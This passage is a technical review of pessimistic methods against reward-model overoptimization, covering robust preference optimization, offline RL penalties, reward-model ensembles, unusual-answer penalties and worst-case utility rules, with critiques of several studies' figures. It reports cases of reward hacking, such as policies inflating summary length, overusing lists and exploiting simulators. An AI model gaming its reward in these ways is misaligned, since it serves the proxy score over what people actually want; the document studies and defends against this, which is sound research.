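Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use this link to train language models. They define a set of plausible reward models and score a policy by its lowest average improvement over the reference policy, minus the usual penalty for moving away from it. Measuring improvement removes any constant difference between the reward models' scales. They also show that a simpler method, training the language model to match a single reward model with an added relative-entropy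 penalty, has a similar effect. This is equivalent to optimizing for the worst case among all reward models that nearly agree with the original about the differences in reward between answers. It is a practical way to enlarge the set, as in the shared-error example.

Fisch and colleagues warn that a small set of candidate rewards may contain no good approximation to the true reward, while a very rich set leaves the policy almost identical to the reference policy. With a rich set, nearly any change from the reference policy will score badly under at least one candidate.

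Their theorem about a finite list of reward models needs a correction. They claim that the policy with the best worst case is always optimal for one of the models on the list, and that it is the closest such policy to the reference policy. The hedging example contradicts this. If the reference policy picks A and B equally often, leaving it unchanged gives the best worst case, but any policy that is optimal for either candidate favours one outcome. The theorem holds if the set also includes every weighted average of its members. One such average scores both outcomes at 5, and leaving the policy unchanged is optimal for that reward.

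### Buckman's two families

Buckman and colleagues derived two families of algorithms for learning from fixed data. Both estimate how much reward a policy would earn and then subtract a penalty, which raises the same question of what the penalty is based on.

An uncertainty-aware algorithm subtracts an upper bound on the estimation error at each step. The bound must come from an uncertainty function that, with a chosen probability such as 95 per cent, is at least as large as the true error for every policy at once. A proximal algorithm instead subtracts a penalty for departing from the empirical policy, which is the one reflected in the actions recorded in the data. It measures the departure by total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities.

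A one-step problem shows the difference. The data contain 900 records of action a, with an average reward of 0.5, and 100 records of action b, with an average of 0.8. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the errors in these averages to about 0.05 for a and 0.15 for b, with 95 per cent confidence. The table shows each policy's score with both penalties at full strength.

| Policy | Estimated reward | Uncertainty penalty | Score | Proximal penalty | Score |
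|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Copy the data | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Always b | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The uncertainty-aware algorithm switches to b because a hundred records are enough to show that b is better, while the proximal algorithm copies the data because b was rare in them. The proximal algorithm's penalty depends on b's share of the records, not their number, so the penalty would still be 0.90 with a million records of b and nine million of a.

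Buckman and colleagues derive the proximal penalty from the uncertainty penalty in two steps. They first rewrite the uncertainty about a new policy, exactly, as the uncertainty about the empirical policy plus a term for every action that the two policies take with different probabilities. They then replace the real uncertainty about each action with the largest possible error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so no estimate can be wrong by more than that. Errors can also build up over later steps, so the limit on the total is 1/(1 − γ)². They drop the actions that the new policy takes less often, which can only raise the limit. This leaves the total variation multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)², plus the uncertainty about the empirical policy, which is the same for every new policy and so doesn't affect which policy is chosen.

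A proximal algorithm is thus an uncertainty-aware algorithm that treats every action as though the data contained nothing about it, which makes it extremely cautious. With γ = 0.9, values run from 0 to 10, but the penalty for taking actions entirely different from those in the data is 100 at each step. The guarantee against overestimation requires the full penalty, but Buckman and colleagues note that the algorithm just copies the data once the penalty reaches 1 − γ of its full strength, here a tenth.

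Since any real information about the errors gives a tighter limit, they conclude that uncertainty-aware algorithms are "strictly better", and their experiments broadly agree.

But these families don't correspond neatly to the two answers. In its simplest form, an uncertainty-aware algorithm subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each action in each state. This gives a single pessimistic reward function, and it is also a worst-case rule over every combination of reward errors up to those amounts, because one combination makes every reward as low as possible. The proximal penalty depends on a whole policy's action probabilities, so no fixed reward for each action can reproduce it. Buckman and colleagues' result therefore supports a detailed account of what the data show over a crude one, but isn't evidence for either a set of candidates or a single function.

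They also find a benefit from hedging within the uncertainty-aware family. When the data contain two records of each of two actions, limiting the error of the whole policy at once, rather than adding up a limit for each action, makes the limit about 29 per cent lower for choosing between them at random than for always taking one. This is because the errors in the two averages are unlikely to be at their worst together. The drawback is that the limit has to hold for more policies, so it rises for all of them. Limiting the errors over many steps jointly would be tighter still, but it would lose the guarantee, which standard planning methods need, that no round of improvement makes the policy worse.

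### What the comparison presupposes

The "strictly better" claim assumes that a valid uncertainty function exists, as Buckman and colleagues acknowledge. For small problems, they can construct one by counting records. Their bounds cover the error from having a small sample of a fixed environment, and these bounds shrink as the sample grows.

Counting judgements gives no such help with Novel. Even if people have judged a million situations that all left privacy intact, the count for situations without privacy is zero. With no records, the best limit is the trivial one, and the uncertainty-aware penalty is as large as it can be. The advantage of the uncertainty-aware family therefore comes from situations that the data cover at least partly. The trivial limit also requires a known range. Rewards in these problems run from 0 to 1 by definition, but nobody has fixed how low a utility can go.

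The conclusion can even reverse if an engineer uses a measure that doesn't validly limit the error. In the shared-error example, the candidates' scores for Novel had a standard deviation of 3.9, but all of them could be wrong by 50 points or more. An algorithm that subtracted a few standard deviations would appear to account for uncertainty but lack the guarantee. A cruder penalty would be safer if it exceeded the error.

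Neural networks made this a practical problem in 2020. When a network learns from one situation, its estimates for others change too, so counts no longer limit the error. Buckman and colleagues wrote that none of the many methods for estimating a network's uncertainty was sound enough for their purpose. Only the trivial limit was available, so only the proximal family had a theoretical basis for neural networks. They expected better limits to make the proximal family obsolete.

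### A limit for reward models

Later work has partly filled this gap. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, derive a limit for reward models from the network's last layer. This layer turns a question and answer into a list of numbers e, called an embedding, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. With a chosen probability, the error in the reward is at most

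b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e) + a constant.

The matrix M summarises the embeddings of the training answers, and b depends on the data and the chosen probability. Suppose embeddings have two entries, all 100 training answers have the embedding (1, 0), and M also includes a small standard adjustment of 1 for each entry. The first part of the limit is then about 0.1b for another answer with the embedding (1, 0), and b for an answer with the embedding (0, 1). It therefore acts like a count of features instead of situations.

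The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and a further condition on how the network learns. Real networks have a finite width, although Zhang and colleagues argue that similar assumptions have worked well in other research on language models. They also leave out the constant, because it is the same for every answer and doesn't affect comparisons between answers. But without knowing its size, an engineer can't tell whether the penalty covers the whole error, as Buckman and colleagues' guarantee requires. The result goes beyond the trivial limit in theory, but it doesn't give engineers a complete uncertainty function for the networks they use.

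Zhang and colleagues then apply the worst-case rule to the weights of the last layer, training the language model to do well under the least favourable set of weights within the limit. Most earlier methods penalised each answer separately. Suppose half of a policy's answers have the embedding (0, 1) and half have (0, −1). An error in the second weight raises the score of one half as much as it lowers the score of the other, so the policy's average reward is correct. The worst-case rule over whole reward functions therefore applies no penalty, whereas penalising each answer separately subtracts b. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method is never more pessimistic than the separate penalties, for the same reason that the worst-case rule gave the hedge 5 points and the envelope gave it 0. They present this as an advantage, since too much pessimism can prevent the model from improving. Still,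 each user receives only one answer, and a user who gets an overrated answer doesn't benefit when someone else gets an underrated one.

The search for the worst weights has an exact solution. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's answers minus the average embedding of a set of acceptable reference answers. The policy's lowest expected advantage over the reference answers is its estimated advantage minus b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g). The square root is a distance between the policy's typical answer and the typical reference answer, and it gives more weight to differences in features about which the training data contain little information. In this case, the worst-case rule over infinitely many reward functions is a distance penalty on the policy as a whole. Like every learned measure of distance, the penalty misses any change that the embeddings don't capture.

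## What have experiments found?

The theory explains when pessimism would help, but not how wrong real reward models are or whether pessimism catches their errors. To find out, an experimenter needs a measure of true quality that the system under test can't see. Researchers have used the real score in a game, the correct answer to a maths problem and the rating from a larger reward model. None of these is the same as human value, so it matters which one a study used.

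### Learning from recorded play

In 2020, Buckman and colleagues tested both of their families of algorithms on a gridworld, a simple simulation in which a program moves between squares to earn rewards. Four programs learned only from the same recordings of play. One copied the recorded player, and one treated the recorded averages as accurate, however few records they came from. The third used the uncertainty-aware penalty, and the fourth used the proximal penalty. The researchers then measured how much reward each program earned in the simulation.

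One test used 2,000 recorded moves and varied the recorded player's skill from random to optimal. In another, the player moved at random half the time, and the number of recorded moves ranged from one to 200,000. The results matched the theory's predictions. Trusting the averages worked when the recordings covered many different moves, but failed when they came from a nearly perfect player, who left most moves untried. Copying did only as well as the recorded player. The uncertainty-aware program did best and approached optimal play as the data grew. The proximal program improved somewhat on copying but then levelled off, because its penalty doesn't shrink with more data.

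Buckman and colleagues then trained neural networks on 500,000 recorded moves from each of four MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games. With neural networks they could test only the proximal penalty. It generally did well, imitating good players and improving somewhat on more random ones. The exception was Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road. The pessimistic program barely improved on copying there, although the program that trusted the averages played almost perfectly when the recorded player was moderately random. The recordings apparently contained enough variety to make the plain estimates reliable, but the penalty kept the pessimistic program from using them.

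All these recordings included the game's real rewards, so the programs could go wrong from seeing too few moves but not from a wrong description of what counts as a good result. The tests therefore support pessimism where data is limited, but limited data is only part of the problem with utility estimates.

### Several reward models instead of one

Later experiments tested pessimism about the reward itself. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, then trained much smaller reward models, with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on these labels. Each ensemble contained five small models trained on the same data, differing only in their random starting values and the order of the data. In some tests,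 the team reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

The experiments compared a single small reward model with three ways of combining the scores of five: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. In the first set of tests, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and the system returned the one with the highest combined score. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final quality over a single model by up to about 30 per cent when the choices between answers in the training data were correct, and by up to about 75 per cent when a quarter were reversed. Quality never fell as the number of answers grew under the two pessimistic rules, but it eventually fell under the average when the training data contained reversed choices.

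The second set of tests used the scores to train the language model, which makes errors in the scores matter more. The pessimistic rules reduced the loss of quality but didn't prevent it. Combining them with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented the loss without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing the loss required a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting language model was significantly worse.

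Training several complete reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested an ensemble that needs less, in which one network has three separate output layers. It again measured quality with a larger reward model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 1.3 billion for the tested models. Measured quality rose and then fell when training used a single reward model, and using the three-output network countered the fall.

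These designs suit ensembles, because random label errors and random starting values affect each member somewhat differently. But human judgements may mislead every member in the same way. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues therefore trained reward models on human judgements of summaries and of a digital assistant's replies. They also trained models to check whether a summary was consistent with its source.

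A reward model usually starts as a network pretrained on a large body of ordinary text. Eisenstein and colleagues also compared ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. To do this, they pretrained five networks of each size and then trained each one five times on the judgements, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

All 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar examples. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models agreed with human choices 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 64 new summaries, they picked the same one 43 per cent of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26 per cent if they didn't. Models with similar accuracy on familiar examples therefore often disagreed about which new summary was best,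 and a worst-case rule relies on this kind of disagreement.

The next table shows the win rate for these summaries, which is how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the original language model. Summaries selected using a single reward model won 85.3 per cent of the time.

| Rule over five reward models | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 87.3% | 90.0% |
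| Average minus one standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Lowest score | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Separate pretraining helped under every rule, but the pessimistic rules did no better than averaging, except with the smallest reward models, where subtracting a standard deviation scored 73.1 per cent against 72.1. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging, which cancels errors that the members don't share, rather than from penalising disagreement. Coste and colleagues found a different result with reversed choices, where averaging failed and the pessimistic rules worked. One possible reason is that they selected from thousands of answers instead of 64, which gave them far more chance of finding one that several members overrated.

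The differences were larger when Eisenstein and colleagues used the scores to train the language model. For the assistant's replies, they reduced the coefficient on the usual distance penalty from 0.1 to 0.025. With the smallest reward models, quality as measured by the larger model fell from 1.43 to −0.35 for a single model, and from 1.50 to 0.04 for the average of five that shared their pretraining. For five with separate pretraining, it fell only from 1.51 to 1.22. Using more diverse candidates made the system much less dependent on the distance penalty.

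The larger reward model was trained on the same judgements as the models it was assessing, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a second judge, a general language model that had not been trained on them. It also rated the ensembles higher, but it found more cases in which further training made the answers worse, so using the first judge alone would have understated the problem.

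### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that training exaggerated and that ensembles of separately pretrained models did not prevent. In the human data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected replies were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's replies were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the original. On the factual task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

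These are real cases of the shared-error example. People slightly preferred longer summaries in the original judgements, and the reward models extended that preference to lengths people had never approved. Each model learned a pattern that was roughly right in known territory, and all of them extended it in the same direction beyond that territory.

The evidence is strongest for the factual summaries. All five members encouraged leaving things out, so the worst-case rule would have had no member to follow that discouraged it. Training against three of the five members raised the share of lists to about half, while training against the other two had less effect. The ensemble in this test used the average score, so the result doesn't show whether the worst-case rule would have followed the two members that rewarded lists less.

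Eisenstein and colleagues suggest a reason based on earlier research, which found that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but are too confident about examples far from the training data. An optimiser moves answers away from that boundary, into regions where all the ensemble's members extrapolate in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research on methods that explicitly measure how far answers have moved from the examples people judged, which is the idea behind built-in pessimism.

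### Penalising unusual answers

Yu and colleagues tested such a method, which subtracts a penalty when a second network fails to predict the reward model's internal features. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question in three sets of reasoning problems: GSM8K (school maths), MATH-500 (harder maths) and BigBench-Hard (a mix of difficult tasks). They measured true quality by whether the selected answer was correct. The second network was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, so the other two sets also tested whether its ability to detect unusual answers carried over to other problems.

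The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at whichever number of answers worked best and then at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K: best | At 512 | MATH-500: best | At 512 | BigBench-Hard: best | At 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Smallest prediction error | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

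The reward model's choices became worse on every set as the number of answers grew. The penalty reduced this decline on every set and removed most of it on GSM8K. In a separate GSM8K test with 512 answers, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.2 per cent to as much as 81.0 when the second network predicted the reward model's features, but only to 74.9 when it predicted those of a random network.

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard (second row of the table), picking the least unusual answer worked better than combining that rule with the reward model. The reward model made the selection worse, so these two results are evidence for avoiding a bad utility estimate rather than for correcting a useful one. A system that always picks the least unusual answer can avoid bad surprises, but it can't recognise an unusually good answer.

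The 1.7 per cent score on BigBench-Hard is also suspiciously low. Many of the benchmark's tasks offer only a few possible answers, so guessing should score much higher. The reward model may have been selecting answers in a format the checking program couldn't read, and the penalty may have helped partly by restoring the usual format. Restoring the format would still be useful, but it is different from selecting answers with better reasoning.

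Yu and colleagues also prove that the method can help in a simplified setting where an answer's true quality is a linear function of its features. Under several strong conditions, the method's average advantage over ordinary selection grows at least as fast as the square root of log N, where N is the number of answers. These conditions include assumptions about the reward model's errors and the network that detects unusual answers, and the theorem does not establish that real reward models meet them.

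### Discounting rewards when estimates disagree

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, returned to small simulated worlds to test a pessimistic rule that divides instead of subtracting. The program keeps five estimates of the long-run reward from each action and also receives ratings from three simulated human annotators. With the settings used in the main tests, an action's score is

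average estimate / (1 + spread of the estimates + spread of the ratings),

where each spread is a standard deviation. An estimate of 10 counts as 5 if the two spreads are 0.5 each. The same formula turns −10 into −5, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. RogerDearnaley intended this effect for situations worse than disorder, but Singha's formula applies it to any action with a negative estimate.

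In a grid of 36 squares, the goal was worth 10 points and a trap gave 4 points on every visit, although those visits counted against the true objective. An ordinary learning program visited the trap about 16 times per episode, while the program that discounted by both the spread of its estimates and the spread of the ratings almost never did. Discounting by the spread of the estimates alone led to 4 visits, and by the spread of the ratings alone to 9. When the program measured both spreads but didn't use them in the score, it made 13.5 visits. As with the robot that was unsure about lava, the program needed a rule for acting on its uncertainty.

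However, the simulation helped the program find the trap. One annotator's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so high disagreement marked the places the program had to avoid. Real raters might all approve of a trap, as the reward models did with overlong summaries. The test shows that the program can use disagreement to avoid traps, but not that real raters would disagree about them.

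It is also unclear whether the program learned the task. Its true return was −4.0, exactly what it would get by taking all 40 permitted steps, losing 0.1 on each, without reaching the goal. Its observed return was 9.1, about what it would get by going almost straight there. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true returns, but these averages differ by 13.1. The main result is a 93.6 per cent reduction in trap visits on a larger grid, from about 4,290 to 274. Another table lists 141 and 10 for a grid of the same size, also over the last 100 episodes. Both show a large reduction, but they can't both describe the same experiment.

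Singha also tested simulated walking robots. For one robot, a separate policy penalized for jerky movement had a return of about 108, so Singha took 110 as the return for proper walking. Standard programs reached about 350, which Singha attributes to exploiting the simulator, while the discounting program stayed near 110. But a higher return might also reflect better walking. Without an independent measure of how well the robots walked, a program could pass this test by learning less.

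### Can caution make later training worse?

All these methods apply caution while a system is choosing or learning. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training a language model cautiously on fixed data before training it further against reward models. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on recorded preferences, using a coefficient β of 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38 to control how strongly each version stayed close to the original. They then trained each version on maths problems, using the average score from three small reward models, and measured true quality by the share of correct answers.

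To measure damage, Sahoo and colleagues divided the average reward-model score and the share of correct answers each by its starting value, then subtracted the second result from the first. They summed this gap over all of training, counting only the periods when it was positive. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, so the most cautious version apparently suffered the most damage. The researchers conclude that engineers should calibrate caution rather than maximise it.

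The measure is too fragile to support this conclusion. For the least cautious version, the gap at times fell to about −3,000,000. The formula would give such a number if the model had answered no questions correctly at the first measurement, because it would then divide the share of correct answers by a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Any later correct answer would make the gap hugely negative, and the total counts negative gaps as zero. The least cautious version may therefore have scored well because of its starting accuracy rather than its later behavior.

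The coefficient β affected the cautious first stage and also set the strength of a distance penalty in the second, so Sahoo and colleagues can't attribute the difference to the first stage alone. With only three settings, the totals would rise in this order by chance one time in six, and the study gives no error bars for them.

Their explanation doesn't fit their measurements either. They argue that caution makes a model's answers less varied and pushes them outside the reward models' training data, where the scores are easy to exploit. But entropy, which measures this variety, was almost the same in all three versions, and the most cautious version's answers were the closest to the training data. The mathematical argument in the appendix is meant to support their claim, but it leads to the opposite result, that entropy rises with β. An early restriction might still make later training worse,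 but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

### Disagreement and distance in the same test

A fair comparison of the two approaches would use the same reward models and the same answers for both, put equal effort into tuning them, and use a judge trained on different data. It would also include both errors that only one candidate makes and errors that all of them share. The comparisons in these studies fall well short of this.

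Buckman and colleagues' gridworld experiment gives the cleanest comparison, because all the programs used the same recordings and the simulation measured their quality exactly. The uncertainty-aware penalty performed best, but it relied on counting records rather than on disagreement within an ensemble. The proximal penalty measured distance from what the recorded player did, whereas in a test of utility estimates the relevant distance would be from the cases people had judged.

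Coste and colleagues compared pessimistic ensembles with a single reward model plus a penalty on how far the language model had moved from its original behaviour. That penalty didn't distinguish a harmless change of style from an answer the reward models couldn't score reliably, so its poor performance is weak evidence about a penalty on unfamiliar answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles and penalties on distance from the original behaviour complement each other.

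Singha includes a figure comparing the discounting program with a pessimistic method called "Caution" in a region where the rewards are artificially high. Caution's rewards jump when it enters the region, while the discounting program's stay level. But Singha doesn't describe how Caution works or give its results in numbers. The discounting program also increased its own penalty on entering the region, which it didn't do in the main tests. The figure therefore doesn't show whether disagreement is a better warning than novelty.

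The most useful hint may be a side measurement by Sahoo and colleagues, in which two possible warning signs moved in opposite directions. Between the least and most cautious versions, the answers' average distance from the reward models' training data fell from about 0.175 to 0.163, while disagreement among the three reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09. A penalty on distance would therefore have favoured the most cautious version's answers, and a penalty on disagreement the least cautious version's. A system that used only one of these signals could miss a warning from the other. The changes are modest, however, and come from single runs.

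### What stands in for human values

When a larger reward model is the measure of quality, it gives every answer a definite score, however strange, and the smaller models have to approximate that score from limited and sometimes incorrect data. This tests errors caused by poor data well, but it can't include cases like Armstrong's teddy bears, where people's values don't yet determine an answer. Using correct answers to maths problems instead avoids the risk that the larger model shares the smaller models' errors, but those answers are just as definite for unusual problems as for familiar ones.

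Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the training choices at random to simulate disagreement among human raters, who typically agree only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. This method also assumes that all disagreement comes from mistakes about a single correct ranking. Some raters may simply value different things, in which case a system that recovered the original ranking would favour some raters' values over others'.

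Most of these studies also report averages over many questions, where one terrible answer has little effect. A method that raises the win rate from 85 to 90 per cent might still choose something disastrous once in ten thousand questions. The reason for rejecting Novel is a single possible loss of 60 points relative to Familiar, and an average over ordinary summaries includes no loss of that kind. None of the language-model tests let a system act in ways that could permanently change the situations people were judging.

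Failures are more informative than successes in these experiments. If five reward models can't detect that a summary has become too long, there is little reason to expect a similar set of candidate utilities to detect what is wrong with a plan to abolish privacy. Passing a test shows only that a method can handle the errors in that test, which are probably easier to detect than the flaw in such a plan.

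An experimenter could get closer to the privacy story by holding one important feature constant in every training example and then letting the optimiser change it. People who took no part in the training could judge the results. The robot that had never seen lava faced a small version of this test, but its designers already knew lava was bad. A harder version would use a feature whose importance people discover only when they see it change.

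## How strong should the pessimism be, and when should it give way?

Every pessimistic rule has a number that someone must choose, such as how many standard deviations to subtract or how many points to deduct per unit of distance. In the small example, these numbers determine whether the agent picks Familiar, Variant or Novel. An experimenter can try several values and keep the one that works best, but nobody can use trial and error on a plan that would permanently abolish privacy.

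### Caution that grows with the search

RogerDearnaley uses the optimiser's curse to work out how many standard deviations to subtract. The more options an agent compares, the larger the biggest error among them is likely to be, so the more it should subtract. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, he would subtract enough standard deviations that only about one error in N is higher, where N is the number of options. For 40 options this is about two. His rule of thumb of five suits a search over millions of options, since about one normal error in 3.5 million is that high. He also uses five for 200,000 options, but the same calculation gives only about 4.4.

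| Independent options | Multiple to subtract | Choice in the small example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | Variant |
| 10 | 1.28 | Familiar |
| 100 | 2.33 | Familiar |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | Familiar |

The last column applies each row's multiple to the three original plans, as though the agent had found them among that row's number of options. The agent accepts Variant after comparing three options but rejects it after comparing ten, although the plan itself hasn't changed. Under Smith and Winkler's shrinkage formula, the decision wouldn't depend on the number of options, because an estimate revised with the right prior is correct on average however many the agent compared. Counting options is therefore a substitute for a prior, and an agent needs to do it only if it has no prior it trusts.

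The options are also hard to count. RogerDearnaley would include only those "in the running", meaning their error bars overlap the leader's. If 40 of 200,000 options pass this test, the multiple falls from 4.4 to about 2. This shortens the error bars, so the agent has to repeat the count until the number stops changing. Options can also share errors. He suggests that there can't be more independent options than independent errors in the agent's hypotheses. When the hypotheses are discrete, he takes the number of independent errors to be the number of hypotheses.

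Such a limit exists, but it is looser than he suggests. Suppose the only errors are in the weights of u1, u2 and u3, and that these errors are normally distributed. The weights must add up to 1, so they can be wrong in only two independent directions. However many plans the agent considers, the estimated value of the most overrated one will be too high by about 1.25 standard deviations on average. Treating the three candidates as three independent options would give only 0.43 standard deviations.

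All these figures assume normal errors, and RogerDearnaley expects real errors to have more extreme values. If we know only an error's mean and standard deviation, the chance that it is five standard deviations too high could be as large as 1 in 26. He would then use the low end of the distribution directly. For Novel, the lower bound at any confidence above 80 per cent is −50, the score under u3. Subtracting five standard deviations gives −179, which is lower than the score under any candidate.

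A correction for overestimation changes the agent's choice only if it is larger for some options than for others. Rohin Shah raised this point with RogerDearnaley and said he had no good way to estimate the differences. The standard deviation across candidate utilities is one measure, but it misses errors that all the candidates share.

### A level between none and full

Buckman and colleagues' uncertainty-aware algorithm has a setting α, which multiplies its penalty and runs from 0 (no pessimism) to 1 (the full penalty). Buckman and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss from the policy it chooses is at most

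min over policies of { s + (1 + α)·m } + (1 − α)·M.

Here s is how far a policy falls short of the best one, m is the uncertainty about its value, and M is the largest uncertainty about any policy. Suppose M is 20, the best policy has an uncertainty of 3, and a well-recorded policy is 1 point worse with an uncertainty of 0.5. The loss is then at most 21.5 points with no pessimism, 11.75 at α = 0.5, and 2 with full pessimism.

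Buckman and colleagues' bound never gets worse as α rises, so full pessimism always has the best guarantee. Raising α by 0.1 adds 0.1m to the bound for any given policy and subtracts 0.1M, and m can't be larger than M. The bound therefore doesn't support their claim that the best α generally lies between the two extremes. A middle setting can still lose less in practice when the estimates happen to be good, as they apparently were in the Freeway game.

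A similar setting for the small example scores each plan at (1 − α) times its average plus α times its lowest score, where α can be read as the probability that the weights are worthless and the agent should prepare for the worst. The agent picks Novel if α is below about 0.22, Familiar if α is above about 0.71, and Variant in between. But Variant isn't the best plan under any of the three candidates, so in hindsight the best α would always have been a low one, which selects Novel, or a high one, which selects Familiar. Moderate pessimism is useful only for limiting the loss while the agent doesn't know which candidate is correct.

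RogerDearnaley would also match the assumed worst case to the agent's abilities. He would have a very capable agent allow for the possibility that an unfamiliar action causes human extinction. For a weaker machine that fetches coffee, he thinks a reasonable worst case is setting the building on fire and killing many people. Designers can then base the lowest score on the worst the machine could actually do, though they must judge its abilities correctly.

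### Is doing nothing safe?

If the pessimism is strong enough, the agent rejects every change. Cohen and Hutter mention Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. RogerDearnaley argues that if caution paralyses an agent, its operators should gather more evidence rather than make the next version less cautious. This is sensible as long as they can wait for that evidence.

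Giving inaction a fixed score can lead an agent to do nothing when acting would be better. Suppose an agent controls a city's water gates during a flood worse than any on record. Leaving the gates alone scores 0, −20 and −70 under the candidate utilities u1, u2 and u3, and opening an untested channel scores 5, −10 and −40. Under the worst-case rule, the agent opens the channel, since −40 is better than −70. But if the designer has given inaction a fixed score of 0 because it seemed harmless, the agent will leave the gates alone, although opening the channel is better under every candidate.

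Taylor's low-impact machine avoids this mistake because it gives a score of 0 to whatever would actually happen if it shut down. Compared with that, the channel gains 5, 10 and 30 points. Likewise, a distance penalty should apply to the outcome of inaction as well as to the outcomes of acting, because the world can leave known territory on its own.

Stopping partway through a plan can also be worse than either continuing or never starting. A surgeon who becomes unsure halfway through an operation can't make the patient safe by walking away. An agent that may have to stop should therefore check before it begins whether it can interrupt a plan safely, and prefer plans where it can.

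### How evidence lifts the pessimism

Suppose people look into the loss of privacy and rule out u3. The weights of u1 and u2 rise proportionally, to 0.625 and 0.375, so Novel's average becomes 48.75 and Variant's becomes 13.25.

| Rule after ruling out u3 | Familiar | Variant | Novel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 10 | 12 | 30 | Novel |
| Mean minus five standard deviations | 10 | 8.4 | −23.9 | Familiar |
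| Average minus 5 per unit of distance | 10 | 8.25 | −1.25 | Familiar |
| Same penalty, after a trial close to Novel | 10 | 8.25 | 38.75 | Novel |

The worst-case rule now accepts Novel, but the fixed penalty still blocks it, as RogerDearnaley warned. The lower confidence bound also rejects Novel, even though every remaining candidate scores it either 20 or 50 points above Familiar.

The last row corrects the penalty by basing it on the distance from each plan to the nearest situation that people have judged. Suppose a town gives up privacy for several years and its residents judge the result, which is 2 units away from Novel. The penalty on Novel then drops from 50 points to 10, and the agent chooses Novel.

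But the agent wouldn't run this trial on its own. If value rises evenly between Familiar and Novel, each unit of distance adds about 3.9 points of value but a penalty of 5, so even small steps look bad to the agent. Either people have to extend the known territory for it, or the designer has to make it value the information a trial would provide. People also have to decide what counts as a judgement, since residents who have lived without privacy know more than people who have only read a description. RogerDearnaley similarly argues that before moving people to Mars, an agent should find out whether they would be happy living there, and that asking whether it sounds like fun isn't enough.

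More data doesn't help every cautious method. Buckman and colleagues' proximal algorithm may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data. Buckman and colleagues also compare imitation with uncertainty-aware pessimism when a few recordings of an expert are mixed with many of random behaviour. Imitation gets worse as the random recordings accumulate, while the uncertainty-aware algorithm still behaves much as it would with the expert's recordings alone.

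Evidence usually makes a candidate less likely without eliminating it. The full worst-case rule ignores such evidence, but a confidence set covering a share β of the agent's belief can drop u3 once its weight is low enough. If u3 starts with a weight of 0.2, it can be dropped once the evidence is more than 0.25 × β/(1 − β) times as likely under the other two candidates as under u3.

| Share of belief covered | Required strength of evidence | Answers needed |
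|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.75 | 3 |
| 99% | 25 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 250 | 8 |
| 99.99% | 2,500 | 12 |

The last column assumes that each answer from a person is twice as likely if u3 is wrong, and that the answers are independent. Even great caution then requires few answers, because every tenfold cut in the ignored share adds only three or four. But if everyone shares the same misconception about life without privacy, twelve answers may provide no more evidence than one.

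### Cohen and Hutter's agent

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses a confidence set of this kind. Its hypotheses are world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. At each step, the agent updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule and finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across the set is highest.

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a mentor, which can be a person or an existing policy known to be safe. The agent defers to the mentor when it estimates that the mentor's reward would exceed its own worst case by more than a random margin. It makes this estimate by sampling one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their current weights. It also defers whenever its own worst case is 0.

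Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If the mentor would earn 0.8 and the agent's worst case is 0.3, the agent has a 25 per cent chance of deferring. The agent learns from the mentor's actions what happens in situations it would have avoided, and its worst-case estimates improve.

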